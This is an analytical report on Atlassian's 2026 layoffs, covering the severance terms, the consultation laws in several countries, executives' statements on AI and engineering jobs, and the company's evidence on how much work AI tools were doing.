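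Atlassian split the CTO role between two employees. Taroon Mandhana, previously head of engineering for AI and products, became CTO Teamwork. Vikram Rao became CTO Enterprise and remained chief trust officer. Atlassian called them "next generation AI talent" in its filing and thanked Rajan for building a "world-class R&D organization".

The filing describes Rajan's departure as part of the restructuring but gives no further reason and does not say whether he chose to leave. The Next Web noted that he had not commented publicly. Nothing Atlassian published says it found his knowledge of AI lacking, though its praise for his successors' knowledge of AI might suggest so. Its compliments to Rajan are equally weak evidence that he left on good terms, because companies usually thank departing executives whatever the circumstances.

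The split does fit one of the stated aims of the March cut. Cannon-Brookes wanted "dedicated, accountable leadership teams" for the company's bundles of products and for other parts of the business that bring in revenue. The engineers behind every product used to answer to a single technology chief. There is now one chief for the products that most teams use and another for those aimed at large organisations. Product management is now divided in a similar way. Atlassian's leadership page, *Our people*, lists Ken Exner as chief product officer for "Enterprise & Emerging" and Tamar Yehoshua as chief product and AI officer. It also lists Mandhana under the expanded title "CTO, AI & Teamwork".

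Richardson reported that Atlassian had recently named Chuong as chief financial officer, also starting in March. The executives in charge of the company's finances and of most of its engineers were therefore new to their posts when the job cuts took effect.

When Rajan joined in 2022, he took charge of IT, trust and security as well as engineering, according to People Matters' *Atlassian appoints Meta's former head of engineering Rajeev Rajan*. Rao's title covers trust, but the IT team now reports to human resources, which Cannon-Brookes defended in Information Age's *Atlassian's CEO on why his IT team now reports to HR* (2026). Avani Prabhakar, who heads human resources, is chief people and AI enablement officer.

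## How staff were told, paid and consulted

Atlassian announced the layoffs by video, memo and email, and gave most of those losing their jobs less than a day to say goodbye to colleagues online. Its severance pay was well above the legal minimum in Australia. Employees had little say in the decision, except perhaps in countries where the law required Atlassian to consult them before dismissing anyone.

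### The day of the announcement

The news reached Sydney on the morning of Thursday 12 March, when it was still 11 March in the United States. Cannon-Brookes addressed staff in a video and a written message, according to HRD's *Atlassian cuts workforce by 10% due to AI investment*. In the memo Atlassian published, he wrote that every employee would receive an email "within the next 20 minutes" telling them whether they were losing their job or whether the company was starting consultation in their region.

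Shepparton News reported that about 14,500 employees in 14 countries had to wait for that email, although roughly nine in ten were keeping their jobs. Atlassian had used much the same method when it cut 150 support jobs in July 2025. Staff that time watched a pre-recorded video and then waited 15 minutes, according to *‘The right decision’* (Doraisamy, 2026), an article in an Australian human resources publication.

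Emailing everyone at once avoided the leaks that would have occurred if managers had told 1,600 people one by one over several days, while everyone else wondered about their own jobs. But employees cannot get answers to their questions from an email, and their managers may know no more than they do. Atlassian offered optional one-to-one calls with human resources afterwards.

Departing employees could keep using the company's Slack chat on their phones for 6 to 12 hours, depending on their time zone. Atlassian restricted access to internal Confluence pages to protect customers' data. Companies often cut off access quickly in a large layoff in case somebody copies or deletes files. The restriction would have made it harder for people to hand over unfinished work or collect examples of it for job applications.

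Cannon-Brookes promised a company-wide town hall the following week to answer further questions. By then most of the laid-off staff would have been without Slack access for days, so the meeting was probably more useful to those who stayed.

### The severance package

Cannon-Brookes set out the worldwide terms in his memo. The union Professionals Australia, which represents engineers and technology workers, later published a more detailed list of the Australian terms.

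| Item | Worldwide terms | Australian terms |
|---|---|---|
| Severance | At least 16 weeks' pay, plus a week for each year of service | The same, including any redundancy pay the law requires |
| Notice | Not listed | A month's salary instead of notice |
| Bonus for FY26 | Paid early, for the part of the year worked | The same |
| Technology payment | US$1,000 on return of the company laptop | A$2,709 before tax |
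| Healthcare | Six more months for eligible employees and their families | Not listed |
| Parental leave | Future paid leave paid out in full | Up to 26 weeks' salary for leave already booked or evidenced |
| Visas | Individual support | A$6,000 towards moving home, for holders of the 482 work visa |
| Sign-on and relocation payments | Not listed | No repayment required |

Departing staff could also get help finding a job, either elsewhere in Atlassian or through an outside service, and could keep using the company's counselling programmes for a time.

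The technology payment looks much larger in Australia, where A$2,709 was worth about US$1,900. Atlassian seems to have raised it there so that even its best-paid employees would receive the full US$1,000 after tax. An Australian on the top rate of 47%, including the health levy, would keep about A$1,436, which was almost exactly US$1,000 in March.

To see what the whole package is worth, suppose an engineer in Sydney earns A$150,000 a year and has just completed five years at the company. The legal minimum in the table comes from the National Employment Standards, which set basic conditions for Australian employees. They require ten weeks' redundancy pay for this engineer and, once an employee has passed five years, four weeks' notice or pay instead.

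| Payment | Atlassian's terms | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Severance | A$60,577 (21 weeks) | A$28,846 (10 weeks) |
| Pay instead of notice | A$12,500 (one month) | A$11,538 (four weeks) |
| Technology payment | A$2,709 | None |
| **Total before tax** | **A$75,786** | **A$40,384** |

The engineer would receive almost twice the minimum, and would be paid for unused annual leave in either case. The bonus would widen the gap by about A$10,500 if the engineer's full-year bonus were A$15,000 and the job ended on 12 March, about 70% of the way through the fiscal year.

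The gap between Atlassian's payout and the legal minimum varies with length of service, because the minimum does not rise steadily. The minimum is 16 weeks' pay after nine years, when Atlassian paid 25, but falls to 12 weeks after ten years, when Atlassian paid 26. Long-serving staff did best compared with the minimum; someone with 16 years' service would get 32 weeks' pay instead of 12.

American employees had more to gain from the healthcare extension, since many people in the United States get health insurance through their employer. US federal law does not require severance pay.

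The basic formula gave staff one week more than in 2023, when Atlassian (2023) offered 15 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service. But in 2023 the company also let departing staff receive some of their shares early, and Cannon-Brookes listed nothing similar in 2026. For someone earning US$150,000, the extra week was worth about US$2,900, or 40 shares at the price on 12 March. If they missed out on more shares than that, they were worse off than under the 2023 terms, unless Atlassian covered shares in individual agreements.

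### How departing staff described it

Several employees posted on LinkedIn about losing their jobs. Sophie Matrai, a product designer in Sydney, lost hers 200 days into maternity leave. She wrote that being on leave with a rising mortgage, two children and no family in Australia was "a massive challenge". The promise to pay out future parental leave may have been worth little to people so far into their leave, because Atlassian would cover only 26 weeks (182 days).

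Luciano Leggieri, a software engineer, hoped to find another job in the San Francisco Bay Area before his work visa expired. If he could not, he planned to look in Sydney. Most foreign employees on American work visas have up to 60 days after their job ends to find a new employer, change their immigration status or leave the country. The 16 weeks of severance pay would not normally extend that period.

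Others wrote that they were grateful for their time at Atlassian and proud of the problems they had worked on with clever colleagues. These posts are a skewed sample, because people looking for work have good reason to be polite about a former employer in public, and those who were angriest may have spoken to reporters anonymously or kept quiet. Capital Brief reported a harsher mood among staff. It described the resentment over Cannon-Brookes's reference to strong performers, and months of internal unrest before the cut at a company that had promoted itself as open and free of "BS".

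The complaints were mostly about how the dismissals were handled and what they implied about people's work, rather than the money. The union Professionals Australia called the package "pretty decent". It had a reason to praise the package, because it was using Atlassian's terms to embarrass WiseTech, an Australian logistics software company that was cutting 2,000 jobs and offering only the legal minimum. Still, the union's clause-by-clause comparison supports its view that the package was decent.

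### Why some countries had consultation first

Employment laws differ on whether and how early an employer must consult its staff. Atlassian could notify individuals at once in some countries, but in others it had to discuss its proposals with employees or their representatives before dismissing anyone. Severance terms in those countries were also subject to the talks.

In the United States, the federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, according to WARN Firehose's summary of the law. Employers do not have to consult staff about the layoff unless a union represents them.

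Atlassian filed its California and Washington notices on 11 March, and LayoffTracker lists both layoffs as taking effect two days later, on 13 March. In 2023 the company waited the full 60 days, from 6 March to 5 May, according to the filings listed in Kadoa's *Atlassian US, Inc. Layoffs & WARN Notices*.

The short interval does not prove that Atlassian broke the law. The date may be employees' last day of work rather than their last day on the payroll, or Atlassian may have paid them instead of giving them notice. An employer that gives too little warning generally owes each worker pay and benefits for the missing days, up to 60, and Atlassian's minimum package covered 112 days. But severance does not always offset that debt. It may not, for example, if employees receive it only in return for giving up the right to sue.

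The United Kingdom, where Atlassian also cut support jobs in 2025, requires employers to consult earlier. An employer that proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days must consult a recognised union or elected employee representatives. The talks must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if 100 or more jobs are at risk. They must cover ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and lessen their effects. If Atlassian had opened talks on 11 March, the first British employees could not have been dismissed before 10 April.

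Atlassian has not published how many jobs it cut in Britain. There may have been too few for these rules to apply, because Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Japan and the Philippines together lost only about 230 jobs. Even in smaller redundancies, British employers usually have to consult people individually for the dismissals to be fair.

In Australia, many software engineers are covered by the Professional Employees Award, which sets legally binding minimum conditions for the occupation. Once an employer has made a "definite decision" on major changes, the award requires it to tell the affected staff, discuss the effects and ways to reduce them, and consider the staff's responses. Before dismissing 15 or more people for economic or structural reasons, an employer must also notify the government and any union those people belong to.

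The award requires consultation only after an employer has decided on changes, so Atlassian could lawfully decide to cut its workforce before speaking to Australian staff. It still had to give them a real chance to respond before ending their employment. James Winters, a Sydney engineer with 16 years' service, wrote as if the morning email had made his dismissal final. But the terms the union listed included a search for other roles "before exit", which suggests at least a short gap between the email and the end of employment.

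Employers that treat consultation as a formality can lose in Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (Information Age, 2026) describes a recent case in which the company had already decided to dismiss the man. *Cybersecurity worker wins $56k over flawed redundancy* (Information Age, 2026) describes another, in which a financial technology company failed to consult an employee properly. Neither case involved Atlassian.

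A longer process has drawbacks too. Professionals Australia complained that WiseTech's process had dragged on for months, leaving staff anxious from week to week about whether they would keep their jobs. Atlassian's staff in countries without prior consultation learned within 20 minutes whether they still had a job, but they had no chance to influence the decision beforehand.

### What the union wanted

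Well before the 2026 cut, the union Professionals Australia asked Atlassian for an enterprise agreement, a binding contract on employees' pay and conditions that the Fair Work Commission has to approve. In *Atlassian Enterprise Agreement*, the union said it had written to the founders to request negotiations on its members' behalf. It argued that an agreement would give members confidence in their future at Atlassian. The company does not appear to have replied publicly or made an agreement since.

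Two weeks before the announcement, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) reminded employers in *AI* (2026) that they must consult once they decide to introduce AI that is likely to change people's jobs, and that many union-negotiated agreements require consultation before the decision. If Atlassian had been bound by an agreement that required the same for job cuts, it would have had to discuss its plans with Australian staff before Cannon-Brookes recorded his video, though it could still have gone ahead afterwards.

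The union's membership at Atlassian was growing from almost nothing. The Australian Financial Review (2025) reported in an editorial that about 100 employees of Atlassian and Canva, a design software company, had joined by May 2025. It called this the first time any number of their workers had organised. Even if all 100 had worked at Atlassian, they would have been only about 3% of its roughly 3,500 Australian staff. A union that small has little bargaining power, though an employer can be compelled to negotiate if most of the employees concerned want an agreement, whether or not they are members.

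The union's demands of WiseTech suggest what it considers fair. It asked for higher redundancy payments that rise with service, protection of employees' shares, no repayment of past bonuses, help with retraining and finding work, and a genuine search for other roles before any job is cut. Atlassian's Australian terms met most of these demands, but the clearest omission was protection of employees' shares.

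### Government comment and later legal action

Australian ministers spoke about AI and jobs only in general terms in the months after the cut. On 16 March Dan Mulino, the assistant treasurer, acknowledged that AI was already disrupting some jobs, and suggested that it could also create many that depend on empathy and human contact, according to Michael West Media's *Past disruptions show Australian workers can weather AI* (2026). In *Australia’s labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI*, the employment minister, Rishworth, later cited a government report that had found no evidence of large-scale job losses from AI. She also pointed to an unemployment rate of 4.4% in May 2026. The loss of 480 jobs would barely move a national rate, so that figure isn't evidence of how Atlassian treated the people who held them.

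No lawsuit or tribunal case over the March dismissals appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence that everyone accepted them, because many Australian unfair dismissal claims are settled privately, and employees who take a severance package often sign away their right to sue. New unfair dismissal claims in Australia are now unlikely, since the usual deadline is 21 days after the dismissal.

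In July 2026, HRD's *Atlassian ordered to reinstate engineer sacked over Slack clash with leadership* reported that an American labour judge had ordered the company to take back Denise Unterwurzacher, an engineer it dismissed in June 2023. At a staff meeting about a restructuring that month, Cannon-Brookes had told people who wanted to complain to "go somewhere else". Unterwurzacher replied on Slack with a joke about a rich owner shouting at people whose careers he had just damaged.

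Atlassian argued that the message was a personal insult. The judge found that it was "protected concerted activity", meaning employees acting together over their working conditions, which American law protects even without a union. Atlassian also failed to show that it had disciplined others who posted similar comments that day. The company declined to discuss the ruling because the matter was ongoing.

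## What executives said about AI and jobs

In October 2025, five months before the layoffs, Cannon-Brookes predicted that Atlassian would have more engineers in five years. In the March 2026 memo, he denied that the company's approach was to replace people with AI, but wrote that AI changed the number of people Atlassian needed in some areas. In September 2026, after Atlassian had cut more than 900 research and development jobs, he still expected companies to need more engineers.

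### The October 2025 forecast

Cannon-Brookes predicted that in five years "we'll have more engineers working for our company than we do today". He was speaking to the podcaster Harry Stebbings in an interview published on 13 October as 20VC's *Atlassian CEO, Mike Cannon-Brookes on Why Everything is Overvalued* (2025). Atlassian quoted the prediction in its own article about the interview, under a heading that described AI as "multiplying" engineers rather than replacing them.

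Atlassian CEO Mike Cannon-Brookes expected engineers to become more efficient, but he did not think Atlassian would need fewer of them. According to Video Highlight's *Atlassian CEO, Mike Cannon-Brookes on Why Everything is Overvalued*, an automated summary of the recording, he said that demand for new technology was unlimited and that companies rarely reached the end of their roadmaps, the lists of features they plan to build. If AI makes software cheaper to write, a company can build more of those features and make several attempts at each. The Next Web quotes him as saying that creating technology is "not output-bound".

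Customer support is different because customers decide how many questions they send. If a support desk receives 10,000 questions a month and each employee can answer 500, it needs 20 people. If AI answers 4,000 of those questions, it needs only 12. By contrast, if an engineering team that finishes 60 of the 300 projects on its list each year becomes a quarter faster, it will finish 75 and still have 225 waiting.

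In a joint interview on 12 February 2026 with 20VC and SaaStr, a publication about the software business, Cannon-Brookes distinguished between "input-constrained" work, such as support, and "output-constrained" work, such as engineering. The terms are confusing because he had said in October that creating technology was not output-bound. He seems to have been making the same argument both times, meaning in October that the world would take as much software as companies could produce, and in February that engineers could not produce enough of it.

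A long list of projects does not guarantee anyone a job, though. The number of engineers a company needs depends on how many features it builds and how much work each one takes. If coding fills 30% of an engineer's week and AI halves the time it takes, each feature needs 15% less work, so the company must build about 18% more features to keep the same number of engineers busy. Cannon-Brookes said that coding took up 10% to 50% of a developer's week, which would put the required increase between about 5% and 33%.

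A company will build the extra features only if it expects them to earn more than they cost and can fund them until they do. The forecast therefore depended on Atlassian's budget as well as on how many ideas it had. According to Video Highlight, Cannon-Brookes acknowledged in the same interview that research and development resources were limited.

He still held this view in December 2025, when he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Atlassian CEO Mike Cannon-Brookes About Atlassian and AI* that he expected more developers doing more. Rajan, then still technology chief, expressed a similar view in an interview with the newsletter The Rundown AI shortly before the cut. The newsletter ran the interview under a headline predicting that AI would make engineering "more human, not less".

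### The AI passages in the March memo

Cannon-Brookes wrote in the memo that the savings would help pay for investment in AI, and that AI changed both the skills Atlassian needed and the number of roles required in certain areas. Only the claim about the number of roles implies that AI had reduced the work for people to do.

A company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if AI does none of the work those employees did. *Atlassian CEO*, a report from the German technology news site heise online, treated paying for AI as the main reason for the layoffs. Cannon-Brookes did not say how much of the savings would go to AI, or whether Atlassian would spend the money on engineers, computing power or something else.

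Demand for new skills can also lead to layoffs without reducing the total number of jobs. If Atlassian dismissed 100 engineers who maintained its older Data Center software and hired 100 who could build AI agents, it would have as many engineers as before. But Cannon-Brookes said the company would be smaller and gave no number of new jobs that would offset the 1,600 cut, so a change in skills alone cannot explain the reduction.

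Cannon-Brookes also said that AI had changed the number of roles needed in some areas. In a message announcing layoffs, this can only sensibly mean that those areas needed fewer people. He did not name the areas or any task that AI had taken over, nor did he estimate how many of the 1,600 jobs were cut for this reason.

He said, "Our approach is not 'AI replaces people'." That is consistent with spending the savings on AI or wanting different skills, but it is consistent with needing fewer people only on a narrow reading of "replaces". If AI coding tools let nine engineers do the work of ten and Atlassian cuts one job, no AI system has taken over that engineer's whole job, and the company still relies on people who work with AI. But the engineer is out of work because of AI, which most people would call being replaced.

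Straight after the denial, Cannon-Brookes wrote that people and AI work best together, but that it would be "disingenuous to pretend" that AI made no difference to the roles Atlassian needed. He then called the cut "primarily about adaptation", which leaves AI's role unclear, because a company can adapt to AI, to a falling share price or to both.

He was clearer about the timing of the cut. "But, things have changed", he wrote, and said the standard for a great software company had risen on growth, profitability, speed and value creation, which are measures of business performance. He did not mention anything AI had become able to do since October 2025, when he was predicting more engineers.

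Some news outlets made the memo sound more definite than it was. Business Chief's *Atlassian's CEO Announces 1,600 Job Cuts Amid AI Growth* reported that the CEO said AI had "fundamentally changed" the company's workforce needs. He had used "fundamentally" only about his belief that people and AI together get the best results. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) used the safer term "AI-linked", which would be accurate even if the only link to AI was where the savings went. The article also mentioned a wider slowdown in the technology industry since the pandemic.

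### What Atlassian told the regulator

Atlassian explained the cut to the US securities regulator the same day, in more guarded language. The table compares the memo with the explanation in the main text of the Form 8-K.

| Subject | Memo to staff | Main text of the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Savings to help pay for AI and enterprise sales | The same |
| Profit | "sustained GAAP profitability" | "long-term operational efficiency and sustainability" |
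| Organisation | Dedicated leadership teams, to move faster | Teams reorganised for "more focus and speed" |
| Skills | AI changes the mix Atlassian needs | Not given as a reason |
| Number of roles | AI changes it in certain areas | Not given as a reason |

Atlassian came closest to a general explanation when it said it wanted to "accelerate building the future of teamwork in the AI era". In the filing, it described AI as something to invest in and a period to prepare for. It did not tell the regulator in this part of the document that AI had reduced its need for staff.

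American rules require a company reporting this kind of restructuring to describe the facts and circumstances that led to it. Atlassian mostly described its aims instead. It did not say that AI had already taken over a large amount of work, but this is only weak evidence that AI had not, because these notices are usually short and lawyers tend to keep them general.

Investors could still read the AI passages because Atlassian attached the memo as an exhibit. The company "furnished" the memo rather than "filing" it. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act lets investors sue for their losses if they relied on a false or misleading statement in a filed document when they traded. It does not cover furnished documents, though the general rules against securities fraud still apply to them. Companies routinely furnish announcements, so the choice does not suggest that Atlassian doubted what Cannon-Brookes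 had written.

Other technology companies linked their cuts to AI more directly. Block, the American payments company, cut roughly 4,000 jobs in February 2026, which Business Chief put at 40% of its workforce. The Next Web reported that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, declared a shift to an "intelligence-native" model. WiseTech was spreading its 2,000 job cuts over two years, and its chief executive, Zubin Appoo, said that writing code by hand was no longer the core of engineering. Cannon-Brookes said nothing so specific about engineers' work. He also had a commercial reason to be cautious, because if he had said that AI let Atlassian manage with a tenth fewer people, customers and investors might have concluded that other companies could do the same and buy fewer seats for Atlassian's software.

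### Whether the cut contradicted the forecast

The argument behind the forecast is stronger evidence of a contradiction than the number of engineers. If Atlassian has more software to build than its engineers can manage, and AI lets each of them build more, then each engineer should be worth more to the company than before. That is a reason to keep them, especially when sales are growing by 23% a year. But more than half of the jobs Atlassian cut were in research and development.

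Cannon-Brookes was still distinguishing engineering from support in the February interview, 27 days before the announcement. SaaStr's article on the conversation said that nobody was cutting engineering teams, but added "Not yet at least". On 6 March, five days before the announcement, he discussed how AI would affect different software companies in *Atlassian CEO on the SaaS Apocalypse, AI Agents & What Comes Next* (2026), an episode of The a16z Show, a venture capital firm's podcast. Atlassian was probably well into planning the layoffs by then, since more than 100 staff helped to choose which jobs to cut.

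In his defence, Cannon-Brookes made a forecast about 2030 and did not promise that Atlassian would avoid layoffs before then. He could be right even if the company grows slowly. If 55% of its staff worked in research and development both before and after the autumn's acquisitions, it had about 7,750 people in those jobs at the end of September 2025 and 8,040 at the end of December. Losing 900 would leave about 7,140. Growth of 1.8% a year would bring that back to the September number by October 2030. Not all of these people are engineers, but the growth needed in engineers alone is probably similar.

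He also predicted how many engineers Atlassian would have, but did not say they would be the same people. The company could dismiss some engineers whose skills it no longer wanted and later hire more with different skills. His decision to protect graduates fits this, because he had said in October that more graduates were being hired than before and that new tools made them far more productive than graduates a decade earlier.

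If Atlassian cut the engineering jobs mainly to save money, the cut shows little about whether AI reduces the need for engineers, and Cannon-Brookes could be right about the technology but short of money to act on it. If engineering was among the "certain areas" where AI had reduced the number of roles, he was conceding that greater efficiency could lead to fewer engineers, at least for a time.

Neither explanation makes the forecast false, and nobody can check it until 2030. But the cut weakens his argument for it. Atlassian presumably had as much to build in March as it had in October, and it still cut the jobs of people who would have built it.

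### What executives said later in 2026

In April, Atlassian gave Avani Prabhakar, its human resources chief, responsibility for the company's internal adoption of AI. Her group grew from about 700 people to more than 3,000, according to Information Age, and took in IT, data science, customer technical support and customer engineering. Prabhakar said Atlassian was treating AI as "a cultural transformation first, and a technology shift second". The change made her responsible for both AI adoption and the support staff whose work, on Cannon-Brookes's theory, AI seemed most likely to reduce.

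On the April earnings call, an analyst asked James Chuong, the new finance chief, for measured gains from Atlassian's internal use of AI, but he gave none. The company may have had figures it preferred not to publish, or may not have measured the gains in a way it trusted. Seven weeks earlier, Cannon-Brookes had told staff that AI was changing the number of roles Atlassian needed, and a figure for the work saved would have been the most direct support for that statement.

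Cannon-Brookes discussed the layoffs again in an episode of Decoder, a podcast from the technology publication The Verge, released on 29 September. Information Age reported that he said the cut was an attempt to change the company's "skill mix", which had meant "a lot of very difficult choices". He also said that markets had "changed in their view" of continual hiring in the technology industry. He had been less direct about investors in the memo, where he referred to a higher standard without saying who had set it.

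He also suggested that, with AI, businesses might need fewer people in "input-bound" functions, such as legal work and customer service, and more in creative, "output-bound" functions, such as marketing and engineering. He had made the same argument in October 2025 and repeated it after cutting engineering jobs. In Information Age's account, he was talking about businesses in general and did not say how many engineers Atlassian planned to hire.

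The March cut does not follow the pattern he described. Research and development accounted for 62% of the severance cost, while the category that includes customer support accounted for 10%. Support and legal staff should have been hit hardest if AI was the main reason for the cut and his theory was right. The 150 support jobs Atlassian cut in July 2025 fit his theory much better. His other explanations, the change in skills and the change in what markets wanted, are more convincing for most of the jobs lost in March than the idea that AI had left too little work to do.

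Cannon-Brookes also predicted "role blending", in which a product manager, for example, does a bit more marketing and engineering. This could help explain some of the engineering cuts. A team might once have needed a product manager to write the plan, a designer to draw the screens and an engineer to build a trial version. If AI tools let the product manager build the trial version alone, the team may need less of the designer's and engineer's time. Across several teams, this could remove whole jobs, even though AI had not taken over any one person's work. Cannon-Brookes did not say that this had happened at Atlassian.

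He also said that Atlassian's value "open company, no bullshit" did not mean full transparency, because too much detail overwhelmed people and slowed the company down. But he thought employees were owed "clarity on why we are making a decision". The memo met that standard for the layoffs as a whole by giving the company's reasons, but it was much less help to an engineer who wanted to know whether AI had made their job unnecessary.

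Cannon-Brookes did not expect AI agents to replace human workers any time soon, Moore (2026) reported in *'Working with AI isn't single player any more — it's multiplayer'*. On 6 October 2026 Atlassian introduced a system that gives each agent a profile and a named owner, so that colleagues can see who is responsible for its work. Cannon-Brookes told Ang (2026), in *'The accountability is with Mike'*, that if an employee named Mike uses ChatGPT to edit a document, "that's Mike using ChatGPT", and Mike must answer for the result.

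This fits with his insistence that people and AI work best together, but it does not guarantee any particular number of jobs. One employee can be accountable for the work of one AI agent or 20. The support desk in the earlier example could cut its staff from 20 people to 12 and still have a person responsible for every answer its AI agents gave.

Atlassian has continued to make the case for hiring young engineers. Its research group, the Teamwork Lab, surveyed more than 560 technology workers and examined how more than 2,200 new engineering hires at the company used AI. Atlassian argued from the results that companies hiring fewer graduates might be making it harder to get AI past the trial stage. The connection could have another cause, because a company short of money may cut back on both graduates and new technology. The research supports the preference for graduates in the March memo,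 but it comes from a company that had already adopted that policy and sells AI products.

Prabhakar said in an interview with Dina (2026), *‘ROI is an outcome’*, published on 29 October, that a single "super user" of AI raised their teammates' use of it by 56%, and that giving AI models better access to company information had cut their token use by 48%. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and suppliers usually charge by the number used. The first figure shows that employees copy a keen colleague, and the second that Atlassian can run AI more cheaply. Neither measures how much of its employees' work AI had taken over.

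## Whether AI was doing the work

By mid-2026 AI was handling a large share of Atlassian's support questions, and its developers said AI saved them several hours a week. But most of the 1,600 jobs cut were in research and development, where the best measurements suggest that AI raises output by around a tenth. A gain of that size may have made it easier to manage with fewer engineers, but it is weak evidence that AI was the reason for the layoffs.

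### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for the cut, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI had taken over tasks | The deepest cuts fall where AI does the most work, and output holds up with fewer people | Output falls, or Atlassian soon hires people to do the same work |
| Atlassian needed money for AI | Expensive jobs go first, and spending on AI rises, whether or not AI can do the work | Most of the savings go elsewhere |
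| Investors wanted profit | The cut follows a fall in the share price and removes jobs with a lot of stock pay | Atlassian had planned the cut while its shares were still high |
| Atlassian had hired too many people | The teams that had outgrown their workload lose the most jobs | The teams that lost jobs were short of staff |

Some of these predictions overlap. Engineers are expensive and receive much of the stock pay, so a company looking for money or profit would probably cut engineering jobs even if AI had written none of its code. Only the explanation that AI had taken over tasks requires that AI was doing a substantial amount of work by March 2026.

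Overhiring is the only explanation in which AI may have played no part. If investors forced the cut, AI still contributed, because fear about its effect on software companies had helped lower the share price.

### Customer support

The clearest evidence that AI was doing employees' work comes from customer support. In Atlassian's *Shareholder letter Q3 FY26* (2026), published seven weeks after the announcement, Cannon-Brookes reported that AI had resolved over 70% of the more than 100,000 conversations handled by the company's customer support and Loom teams.

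Atlassian's *Leading with Context* (2026), a July report for human resources executives, gives a much lower figure of 38% for the share of customer support issues that AI resolved without human involvement. Both figures can be right if the 70% covers chats that customers started with an AI agent, while the 38% also includes complicated technical problems sent straight to support engineers. Atlassian did not explain the difference.

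It also gave the 70% rate without defining "resolved". If the AI agent answers a login question with a help page and the customer closes the chat, the software may count the problem as resolved, even if the customer gave up, asked a colleague or opened a new request the next day. Asking customers whether the answer worked and checking whether they came back within a week would be a stricter test.

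The 38% figure is more informative because it excludes conversations that an employee had to finish. It could still include conversations that customers gave up on. Atlassian said customer satisfaction had risen, which makes it less likely that there were many of these, but the company gave no number.

Even a reliable resolution rate would not show how much labour AI had saved, because AI usually answers the easy questions. Suppose a support desk receives 1,000 issues, and AI resolves the easiest 380. If those would have taken employees 10 minutes each and the other 620 take an hour each, AI resolves 38% of the issues but saves only about 63 of the 683 hours of work, or 9%.

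If AI resolved 70,000 of the 100,000 conversations, and each would have taken an employee 15 minutes, it saved 17,500 hours, or a year's work for about ten full-time employees. At 30 minutes each, it saved a year's work for about 19. Atlassian did not say how long it took to collect the conversations. If it took three months, the savings would equal about 40 to 80 full-time jobs over that period.

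These estimates are rough, but they are more consistent with the 150 support jobs Atlassian cut in July 2025 than with a cut of 1,600.

### Early studies of Atlassian's coding tools

Atlassian has studied AI in its own engineering teams since 2024, though the early results are now out of date. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, tested a coding agent called HULA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. An engineer chose a task in Jira, and HULA found the relevant files and wrote a plan. Once the engineer approved or edited the plan, HULA wrote the code, ran automatic checks and tried to fix any errors. The engineer then decided whether to submit the result as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before adding it to the product.

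The researchers recorded what happened to 663 tasks between July and September 2024.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of the 663 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked HULA for a plan | 663 | 100% |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 65% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 57% |
| Engineer submitted a pull request | 95 | 14% |
| Colleagues accepted the change | 56 | 8% |

Most of the failures came after HULA wrote the code. Engineers submitted the code for only a quarter of the tasks that got that far. They could instead copy it and finish it themselves, so the 8% may understate how useful it was. In a survey of 109 users, 61% agreed that the code was easy to understand and modify, but only 33% agreed that it accurately solved the task.

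HULA had no visible effect on Atlassian's total output. The company's staff submitted more than 950,000 pull requests in 2024, or about 158,000 every two months on average, compared with HULA's 56 over two months. But coding agents had improved a great deal by March 2026, so the study doesn't show what they could do by then.

A later study, *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026), evaluated an AI tool that reviews code rather than writing it. Atlassian used the tool in more than 1,900 repositories, which store each project's code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, drafted comments on each change, using the related Jira task and Atlassian's review guidelines. A second model removed comments that were factually wrong, and a third removed those unlikely to lead to a correction, before engineers saw the rest.

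In one week of July 2025, engineers changed their code after 38.7% of the AI review tool's comments and 44.5% of human reviewers' comments. By this measure, the AI comments were nearly as useful, although the tool sometimes misinterpreted the code. One engineer complained that it had misidentified JavaScript as PHP, another programming language.

The researchers also compared about 43,600 pull requests that had AI comments with about 43,000 that did not. The median time from opening a request to completing it was 14.4 hours with AI comments and 20.7 without, a difference of 31%. Requests with AI comments had 36% fewer comments from people, an average of 2.9 instead of 4.5.

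The researchers did not randomly choose which requests got AI comments, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For this reason, they also examined 77 weeks of data and found that completion times and human comments both fell after Atlassian introduced the tool widely, though another change at about the same time could have contributed. All the researchers worked for Atlassian, and one also worked at Monash University.

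Much of the time a request takes is spent waiting for somebody to look at it, so finishing one six hours sooner does not save six hours of labour. AI had taken over part of a reviewer's work, but an engineer still had to do the rest and make the final decision.

Atlassian has since reported a larger improvement, saying that pull requests took 45% less time, a saving of more than a day. It also said that Rovo Dev was now the first reviewer on every one. A 45% cut would save more than a day only if requests had previously taken over 53 hours, more than twice the median in the study. The company may have used the mean, which a few very slow requests can raise sharply.

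### Engineers' output in 2026

More recent evidence comes from March 2026, the month of the job cuts, when more than 6,200 Atlassian developers answered a survey. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* (software development lifecycle) reports that those who used Rovo Dev put their typical time saving at four to six hours a week. Atlassian used the 20th-percentile answer, two to four hours, as a more cautious estimate.

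If all 6,093 Rovo Dev users saved five hours each, they would save about 30,500 hours a week, the equivalent of 760 full-time jobs. If they saved three hours each, the total would equal about 460 jobs. Atlassian cut more than 900 jobs in research and development, so the savings its developers reported would amount to half or more of the working time lost through those cuts.

But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Atlassian acknowledged that self-reported savings can overstate the effect. Scattered hours are also hard to turn into job cuts. If eight engineers each save five hours a week, the total equals one full-time job, but the company can cut that job only if the other seven can take over the eighth engineer's work. Atlassian said engineers could use the time for design, debugging and better code, which would raise output or quality without reducing the number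 of engineers.

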